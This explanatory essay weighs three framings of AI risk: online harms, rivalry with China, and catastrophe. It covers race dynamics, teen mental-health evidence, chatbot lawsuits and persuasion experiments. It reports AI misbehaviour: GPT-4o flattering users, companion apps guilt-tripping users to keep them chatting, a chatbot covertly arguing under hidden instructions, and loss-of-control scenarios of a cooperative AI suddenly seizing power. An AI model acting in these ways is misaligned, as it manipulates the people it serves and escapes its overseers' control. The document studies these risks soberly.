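# Online harms, competition with China or catastrophe: how informed people weigh the risks of AI

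## What are the three framings of AI risk, and where did they come from?

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) closely disagree about which of its dangers deserves attention first. Some worry most about online harms of the kind social media made familiar, such as misinformation, manipulation, compulsive use, deepfakes and emotional dependence on chatbots. Others, especially in Washington, worry that China will take the lead in AI and use it against other countries. Still others fear a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, if AI systems become far more capable than people and escape human control. Many people hold more than one of these worries, but which comes first matters because legislators have limited time and a remedy for one danger can make another worse.

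### What a framing is

Each of these positions is a framing, a term from communication research. As Entman explained in *Framing* (1993), someone who frames an issue makes some aspects of it more noticeable and leaves others in the background, and in doing so typically defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. For example, an American news report on a foreign civil war during the cold war would present the war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and American support for the other side as the solution.

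Framing can change a decision even when the facts stay the same. Entman cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One had a guaranteed result, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the experimenters described the guaranteed result as 200 people saved, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when it was described as 400 people dead.

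Calling a view a framing is not a criticism, and a warning about extinction may be both a framing and right. But framings work partly by leaving things out, and the people who hold them find the omissions hard to notice. According to Entman, American news before the Gulf War covered the debate over whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, but left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait because hardly anyone in the political elite was arguing for it.

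For AI, the four parts look roughly like this:

| | Online harms | Competition with China | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem** | AI products mislead, manipulate or hook their users and degrade public debate | China gains the lead in AI and uses it against other countries | AI causes deaths on a vast scale, or humanity loses power over its future |
| **Cause** | Business models that reward engagement; weak regulation | China's ambitions; American slowness | Systems that developers cannot reliably control; misuse; haste |
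| **Judgement** | Companies profit at their users' expense | An authoritarian state should not set the terms for democracies | Nobody may gamble with everyone's survival |
| **Remedy** | Rules for products, transparency, legal liability | Faster development, military adoption, limits on China's access to chips | Safety testing, international agreements, slower development |

The bottom row is the least settled. People who agree on a problem can want opposite things done about it. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) illustrates this in a different AI debate. It used Entman's four functions to sort writing about systems that generate text and images. Five remedies recurred in the media discourse, ranging from expanding access to the technology to resisting it.

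### From mild to extreme, and where the scale fails

The three framings seem to differ in severity. Online harms would rank as the mildest, since they already happen and societies have lived with something like them for years. Competition with China would rank in the middle, because great-power rivalry is dangerous but familiar. Catastrophe would rank as the most extreme, and it has no precedent.

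The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a more careful version of such a scale in *Existential Risks* (2002), which graded a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. A car theft is a personal risk that he called "endurable" because the victim can get over it, while a fatal crash is also personal but "terminal". An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In the AI debate the term usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers very large-scale harm, such as more than a million deaths, though surveys set different thresholds. A pandemic that killed two million people would be catastrophic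 but not existential.

Most arguments for existential risk from AI start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AGI to match the most competent humans, while others mean any system that could automate most human work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Superintelligence might follow AGI quickly if AI systems took over AI research. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change much.

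Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of ways this could happen. At one extreme, a single system behaves cooperatively and then suddenly seizes power. At the other, people gradually hand over economic, political and social functions until they can no longer take them back.

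Competition with China fits badly on any such scale because it concerns who holds power, and the resulting harm could be almost any size. Falling behind could mean losing export markets to Chinese firms or living permanently under a foreign dictatorship. In Bostrom's categories, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover, while a permanent one would be existential.

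It also matters who wins. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state to build superintelligence could easily neutralise every rival's defences and then maintain an unassailable world order. An American who holds this belief may regard the outcome as a disaster if China gets there first and as something close to a success if the United States does, whereas extinction would be a disaster whoever got there first. Yet people who hold the dominance doctrine and people who expect extinction both expect superintelligence soon and expect it to be overwhelmingly powerful. They disagree about whether its operators could keep it under control, and the most alarming version of the China argument depends on the more optimistic answer.

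Ranking the dangers by severity also leaves out how likely each one is and how much anyone can do about it. A moderate harm that is certain to occur can deserve attention before an enormous one that almost certainly won't.

### Losing the race and racing

The word "race" covers two risks that call for different responses. The risk of losing the race is that China gains a lead in AI and uses it against other countries. The risk of racing is that competition leads companies or states to neglect safety or go to war, whoever is ahead. Rendall and colleagues list three perils of a contest between the superpowers: a rival might overtake you, the contest might start a war, and humanity might lose control of what it builds. The first is a risk of losing, while the other two are risks of racing because they can harm the leading country as easily as the one behind.

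Believing in an arms race can do damage even if one side has imagined it. In the late 1950s, American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear-capable missiles, and the United States built more of its own to close the "missile gap". By the early 1960s it was clear that the United States had been ahead all along. *A Race to Extinction*, in the Harvard International Review, uses this history to argue that the mere perception of an AI arms race may lead companies and governments to cut corners on safety. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubted that a race to AGI was under way, although they saw the rhetoric moving in that direction. Werner argued in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024)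 that if Chinese leaders come to believe American claims that whoever falls behind in AI will stay behind for good, they will have strong reason to speed up or to try to stop their rivals.

Even people who agree that America must win the AI race draw opposite conclusions about policy, because they define winning differently. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, traces the split through two administrations. Under President Biden, officials who thought AGI might arrive soon and give its first owner lasting dominance tried to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips. Several of President Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near. For David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's",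 which was a reason to sell chips abroad. If winning means market share, selling chips to a Chinese company counts as progress, even though the same sale would help China in a race to AGI.

People also cite the race when arguing about domestic law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a prevailing bipartisan view in Washington that any regulation must avoid hampering the country's ability to outcompete China. People who fear racing conclude from the same rivalry that both countries should accept more restraint. A politician who says the United States is in an AI race could therefore favor either selling chips or withholding them, and either loosening safety rules or tightening them.

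### Where the framings came from

The concern with online harms grew out of disappointment with social media. In the early 2010s, commentators credited the platforms with sparking democratic uprisings in the Arab world. A decade later, according to Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* (2024), front pages carried stories about their role in misinformation and their risks to mental health. Critics of the platforms did much to extend the concern to AI. The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, had spent years on the incentives behind social media before people in the AI industry brought it their concerns. It responded with a widely discussed presentation, *The AI Dilemma* (2023). The group describes recommendation feeds as humanity's "first contact" with AI, which humanity lost, and language models as the second.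 Its co-founder Tristan Harris described the first to TIME as "a race to the bottom of the brain stem". This account also blames competition, though among companies seeking people's attention. The group also warned that humans might go extinct through failing to control AI, so its position spans two of the three framings. *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media Reform* (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023) reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2023, members of both parties shared the view that they must not repeat with AI the mistakes made with social media.

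The China framing has a more definite starting date. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion renminbi. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) includes the line "AI has become a new focus of international competition". American readers seized on such lines. The plan also says that China trailed developed countries in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips, and it calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, which fits less neatly with the idea of a race. The most influential American reply came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*,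 which introduced the commission's final report in 2021, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition". They also called it a contest of values, pointing to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. But they wanted countries to "race together" towards goods such as vaccines, a use of the word that has since become rare. Technology companies and defence contractors helped to spread the idea of a race with China. By 2024 a congressional commission was recommending a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

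Fear of an AI catastrophe is older than the other two framings. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to improve itself could set off an "intelligence explosion". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces this idea through later futurist writing to present-day warnings. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the ways the world might end. His example was a machine that, when told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. At the time, his rough ordering by probability put this danger fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. For two decades the subject remained mostly in specialist literature. Then, on 30 May 2023, hundreds of scientists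 and executives signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories professors at Chinese universities, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign.

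### Informed people, and views that fit none of the three

The informed people in this debate are AI researchers, specialists in AI safety, security officials, foreign-policy experts and commentators who follow AI but don't build it. They know about different things. Someone who trains large models may know little about how the Chinese Communist Party makes decisions, and an expert on the Party may have no view on whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

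A person's profession doesn't reliably predict their view, though. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by experts on AI, international relations and national security, includes both sides of the argument about racing to build AGI. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, which would be a reason to get through it faster. Another paper is titled "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster". Individuals don't always stay in one camp either. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement, and both have also argued that democracies must develop AGI before authoritarian states do.

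Other writers also divide the field into three, but not in the same way. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, describes doomsayers, reformers and warriors, which comes close to the three framings here. But the reformers' complaints go well beyond online harms, to racially biased policing, hiring software that marks down women's résumés and badly paid contractors in Kenya who do traumatic work for AI companies. Oldenburg and Papyshev group those concerns under critical AI scholarship. Instead of warriors, they have "accelerationists", who think the main danger is that regulation will hold back a technology capable of solving most human problems. Only the people who fear extinction are a separate group in both of these schemes and in Amadori and colleagues'.

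Any division into three framings leaves a lot out. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a computer analysis of news articles and Twitter posts, found so many distinct frames, on topics ranging from smart-home devices to European law, that they had to be grouped by hand into four broad categories.

Two of the omitted concerns, the effect on work and the concentration of power, are serious enough that either could rank first. Amadori and colleagues call the expectation that AI will take over some or most of the tasks people now do, without overturning the economic and geopolitical order, the "replacement doctrine". Its adherents include optimists who expect faster scientific and economic progress and pessimists who expect mass unemployment. In the more extreme versions, people take part in the economy only as owners of capital and as consumers. AI could also give a few companies or officials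 so much wealth and influence that no one could hold them to account. This could happen even in a democracy that had won the competition with China, had full technical control of its AI systems and faced no misinformation.

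## How strong is the case for putting social-media and other online harms first?

The case for starting with online harms has four parts. The harms are already happening, whereas a Chinese lead or a loss of control is a forecast. Researchers can measure them, so a government can find out whether a remedy worked. They can reach hundreds of millions of people, since that many now talk to chatbots every week. Finally, social media shows the danger of waiting to act. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody can foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are obvious, people depend on it and change is expensive.

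Most of the disagreement is over the fourth step, because it assumes that social media did serious damage and that chatbots will do similar damage.

### From the feed to the chatbot

A social media feed has far more posts available than anyone could read, so a model predicts how likely the user is to click, comment on, share or keep watching each one. The platform weights those predictions, adds them up and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. The user's reactions then become training data. This system can promote upsetting posts without anyone intending it, because those posts get reactions. In 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. According to internal documents that the Washington Post reported in 2021, the company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain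 misinformation. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

Evidence on what such ranking does to users is more mixed. Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking showed people angrier and more partisan posts than a chronological feed would have, and that users did not prefer the political posts it picked. But Guess and colleagues (2023) detected no change in political polarisation when they gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election.

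Unlike a social-media feed, which ranks other people's posts, a chatbot writes to one person at a time, adapts to what that person has just written and may draw on earlier conversations. Engagement can still shape it through training, because people like being agreed with and a system trained on their approval learns to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

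The other difference is that users can become attached to a chatbot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) coined the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Until recently only people could produce such text, so readers treat it as a sign of beliefs and feelings. Users attributed understanding even to ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, and Freire and colleagues think that knowing you are talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent this. Companies can exploit this tendency. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined what popular companion apps wrote when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints about something the user would miss, and in experiments these tactics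 kept people chatting for longer.

So a chatbot can hold someone's attention in a more intimate way than a feed does. The business incentive differs somewhat, because a subscriber who chats for an extra hour costs the company money, although the company still wants that subscriber to renew. Advertising brings the incentive closer to that of social media, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

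### The dispute over teenagers

The best-known account of social media's effects is *The Anxious Generation* (2024) by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In the early 2010s, as adolescents in the United States and several other countries moved their social lives onto smartphones, anxiety, depression and self-harm rose sharply among them, especially among girls. Haidt argues that smartphones and social media were the main cause. His evidence includes a British survey in which girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about three times as likely to be depressed as girls who spent none.

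His critics find little evidence of harm in the same kind of survey. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Eating potatoes had almost as strong a negative association with well-being. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) answered that this analysis combined social media with television and girls with boys. When they looked only at girls' social media use, they found correlations of up to about 0.2.

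A correlation of 0.2 still accounts for only 4% of the variation, but this is compatible with the tripled rate of depression. The heaviest users are a minority, so they can differ greatly from non-users even if the relationship is weak across everyone else. Much of the disagreement over effect sizes is about whether to care more about the average teenager or about those at the extreme.

Neither figure shows what causes what. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in her Nature review of Haidt's book that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or differently. Two recent studies that followed the same children over time disagree on whether heavier use predicts later symptoms. Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended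 to be higher a year later, while a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years. Their results, which the university announced in January 2026, showed no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the following year.

Experiments can separate cause from effect, but most have studied adults. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 of them and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch objected that some of the studies had people give up social media for only a day or so, when they might still be missing it, and that longer breaks did improve mood. In a much larger trial, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020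 election. Emotional well-being improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

Haidt has a good reply to these small numbers. A teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, so an experiment on individuals can't show what would happen if a whole school quit. Two economic studies partly support this. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied Facebook's spread across American colleges in the mid-2000s, when it reached different campuses at different times but each whole campus at once. They found that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, slightly more than the effect in the deactivation trial. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that students wanted to be paid $59 to leave TikTok alone for four weeks if no one else left,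 but would pay $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave together.

Social media probably does some harm to the average user and may do a lot of harm to a minority, but researchers have not established that it caused most of the rise in adolescent distress. The analogy with social media is therefore a weaker warning for chatbot regulators than the one they usually hear. But it also shows how long uncertainty can last when researchers start late and companies hold the best data. Teenagers took up smartphones fifteen years ago, and researchers cannot now go back and study the 2010s with a comparison group.

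### Dependence, self-harm and the courts

Teenagers have taken up chatbots faster than researchers have studied them. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on technology, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. The group defined companions broadly, counting general chatbots used for company.

In the most informative early trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people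 may simply have talked to it more. The social media surveys have the same problem. In experiments on companion apps, however, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an estimated 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that was over a million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures do not measure whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with that many users will have many who are considering it. But with so many users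 in distress, ChatGPT's replies matter a great deal.

In the lawsuits, families allege that a chatbot's replies caused harm. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a companion app. His mother sued the company and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury decided whether the product caused the harm.

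The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods, while OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The same month, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides.

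These cases are weak evidence of how common such harm is, because they reach the public through one side's complaint and nobody knows how many people a chatbot has talked out of suicide. But they are better evidence of how the harm happens than anything in the social media dispute. To learn what a feed did to a teenager, a researcher has to reconstruct thousands of glimpses of other people's posts. A chatbot leaves a transcript, so a court can read how it responded to someone planning to die. This probably helps explain why legislators have acted on chatbots for minors sooner than they did on feeds.

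### How persuasive is a chatbot?

The worry about public debate is that whoever controls a popular chatbot could steer what its users believe. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That attempt was too clumsy to persuade many people, but a subtler attempt might go unnoticed.

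There is little doubt left that AI can be persuasive in a two-way conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debating champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

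The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its lead over the debaters, whom they had by then coached. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up, which suggests that audiences can't be relied on to filter out falsehoods themselves. But most of the effect faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

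All of these participants had agreed to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who had not. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited registered voters in three states to use it, and after four weeks of ordinary use randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

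Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. A single open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points. On a broader index of three questions, the covert argument produced a shift of 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation a shift of 0.36.

The covert effort failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Five weeks in, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app for everyone. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues estimated that even among those who did receive the argument, the effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. The chatbot made its case only in passing, in about 50 words, which is a poor substitute for a full argument.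 Users also rated it as slightly more biased than the unmodified version and were less willing to recommend it.

The experiment may overstate the danger, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid people to chat at least ten times a week. It may also understate the danger, because a determined company could train a model to persuade instead of merely instructing it to. The company could also slant many topics at once, although outside auditors would then be more likely to catch it. Together with Hackenburg and colleagues' results, the experiment suggests that persuasion matters most when people seek out a long conversation on the subject. Such conversations are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026.

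### The 2026 midterms

Before the 2024 election, PolitiFact recounts, experts warned of deepfakes that would put words in candidates' mouths, and sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns. American campaigns hardly used AI in their advertising that cycle, and the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements. By 11 October 2026, it had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, with more than $137 million spent on them, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. More than 70% of the videos carried no disclosure. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported a post-election count that put the total at $187 million and attributed 90% of the advertisements to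 Republican-affiliated groups.

The totals are both too low and too broad to measure deception. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identifies the advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and the researchers' own viewing, so it misses any in which the AI is hard to spot. Those it counts range from videos in which AI merely replaced stock footage of a handshake to an advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, which showed a synthetic version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender.

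Talarico won the election. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning to use AI. The result can't show what effect the advertisements had, since nobody knows how Talarico would have done without them. But it fits the prediction in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* that one more message would make little difference to voters already overwhelmed by them.

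The same article allows for weak and indirect effects, which many observers now stress. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to decide they can't know what to believe and so believe nothing. NPR (2024) quoted a similar view of that year's elections around the world, that the information environment had become so polluted that "people just started to give up". This would be a serious harm, but the evidence for it is much thinner than the evidence on persuasion, and trust in American institutions was falling long before deepfakes existed.

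### Are these harms mild?

For the families in the lawsuits, the word is obviously wrong, because a suicide is as severe as any harm can be for one person. Online harms rank low on Bostrom's scale because of their scope, which grows with the number of users. If a product with 800 million weekly users contributed to the death of one in a million of them each year, it would contribute to 800 deaths a year. No one has measured the real rate. The example only shows that a risk too small for any user to notice could add up to many deaths, though still far fewer than the million or more that people usually mean by a catastrophe.

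The more ambitious argument is that damage to public debate makes every other danger worse. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow the idea of a risk factor, which makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens our ability to respond, without being an existential risk itself. War between great powers is the standard example. They propose that existing AI systems can be risk factors through their effects on power and information, even without AGI. If they are right, people concerned only with preventing extinction should still pay attention to recommendation feeds.

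The Covid pandemic offers a partial test. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how much vaccine-sceptical posts on Facebook reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered it by only 0.05 percentage points, because few people saw them. Factually accurate but misleading stories, many from mainstream news outlets, lowered it by about 2.3 points. So what people read online probably did weaken the response to Covid, by enough to matter nationally, but fabrications, which AI makes easier to produce, did very little of the damage. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their plausible path from bad information to disaster as a hypothesis. It's hard to rank online harms first for making other dangers worse until somebody can estimate how much worse they make them.

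Sceptics reply that societies have adapted to new media before. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Orben notes that in 1941 an American researcher judged more than half of the children she studied to be severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Parents and politicians later worried about comics, television and video games, and each panic faded when a newer technology arrived. On this view, chatbots are the next such technology, and people will adapt to them as they did to radio.

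The history supports the reply only in part. Some of those fears were baseless, such as the fear that radio plays would harm children. But cars really were dangerous, and Americans adapted to them with driving licences, better roads and seat belts. Deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than 90% since the 1920s, though tens of thousands of people still die on American roads every year. If chatbots are more like cars than radio, society will cope with the harm by regulating them, and the number of people hurt in the meantime will depend on how early it starts. The sceptics are right that a country can survive decades of such mistakes and correct them later, which gives people who expect an irreversible disaster a reason to put it first.

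## How strong is the case for putting competition with China first?

Many people who put competition with China first also fear an irreversible loss. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay. He thought that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence would soon follow. He compared the military consequences to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology a few decades ahead of Iraq's destroyed a large army and lost few soldiers. If superintelligence packed decades of military progress into a few years, a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the essay's warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

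Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), according to Transformer, that a group of democracies should build up AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need. Authoritarian countries would then have to either become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" it.

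These proposals share three premises: that advanced AI will determine the balance of military and economic power, that a lead in it will last long enough to matter, and that a Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one. All three must be true to justify putting China ahead of every other danger.

### Would the best AI decide the balance of power?

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes superintelligence as a possible "wonder weapon" that could get through any cyber defence and disable an enemy's command systems. Superintelligence could also speed up science and industry so much that its owner outgrew everyone else.

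The political scientist James Fearon doubts the first of these. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to make it stop building bombs. To overcome nuclear deterrence, the owner of an AGI would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence. Destroying them would mean finding every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomber at the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. The rival could make this harder with decoys, and could get round a missile shield by smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country, much as traffickers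 smuggle drugs.

One can always reply that a superintelligence would think of something. Fearon calls this "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. If an AI can do anything that physics allows, no policy offers any protection, and racing to build one makes little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat may be hard to imagine without being improbable. That is a fair objection, but nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of a wonder weapon. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

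Nuclear deterrence also offers only limited protection. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads in its last years, but its economy still stagnated and the state broke up. A country with much better AI might likewise prevail over a nuclear-armed rival in the long run by growing faster, breaking into computer networks and making other countries dependent on its technology. Fearon's argument mainly concerns the power to conquer territory, but the United States and China compete mostly over other things.

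For economic power, though, owning the best model may matter less than getting good models into wide use. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues this from history. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this was because it trained mechanical engineers in large numbers and spread machine tools through many industries. Fearon argues similarly that someone still has to build the factories for a brilliantly designed drone swarm, and that an army has to make thousands of decisions before it can use one. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) goes further and rejects the arms-race metaphor, arguing that AI could drive widespread growth instead of benefiting one country at another's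 expense.

If Ding is right, the competition still matters, and China may be better placed in it than in a race to AGI. The Chinese government's AI+ Initiative, a plan for spreading AI through the economy, aims for AI devices and agents to reach 90% adoption by 2030. Success would be measured by how much useful work AI does across a whole country, which depends on skills, companies' willingness to change and enough computing power to run the models. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) call for democracies to build that computing power together during what they see as a brief chance to pull ahead.

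There is good reason to think AI will matter a great deal to national power. Aschenbrenner's stronger claim, that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest, depends on capabilities that no AI system has yet shown.

### How long could a lead last?

The United States currently leads China in AI. Dan Wang, writing in November 2026 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimated that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. These comparisons cover released models. Companies keep some of their strongest systems private, so the real gap could be wider or narrower.

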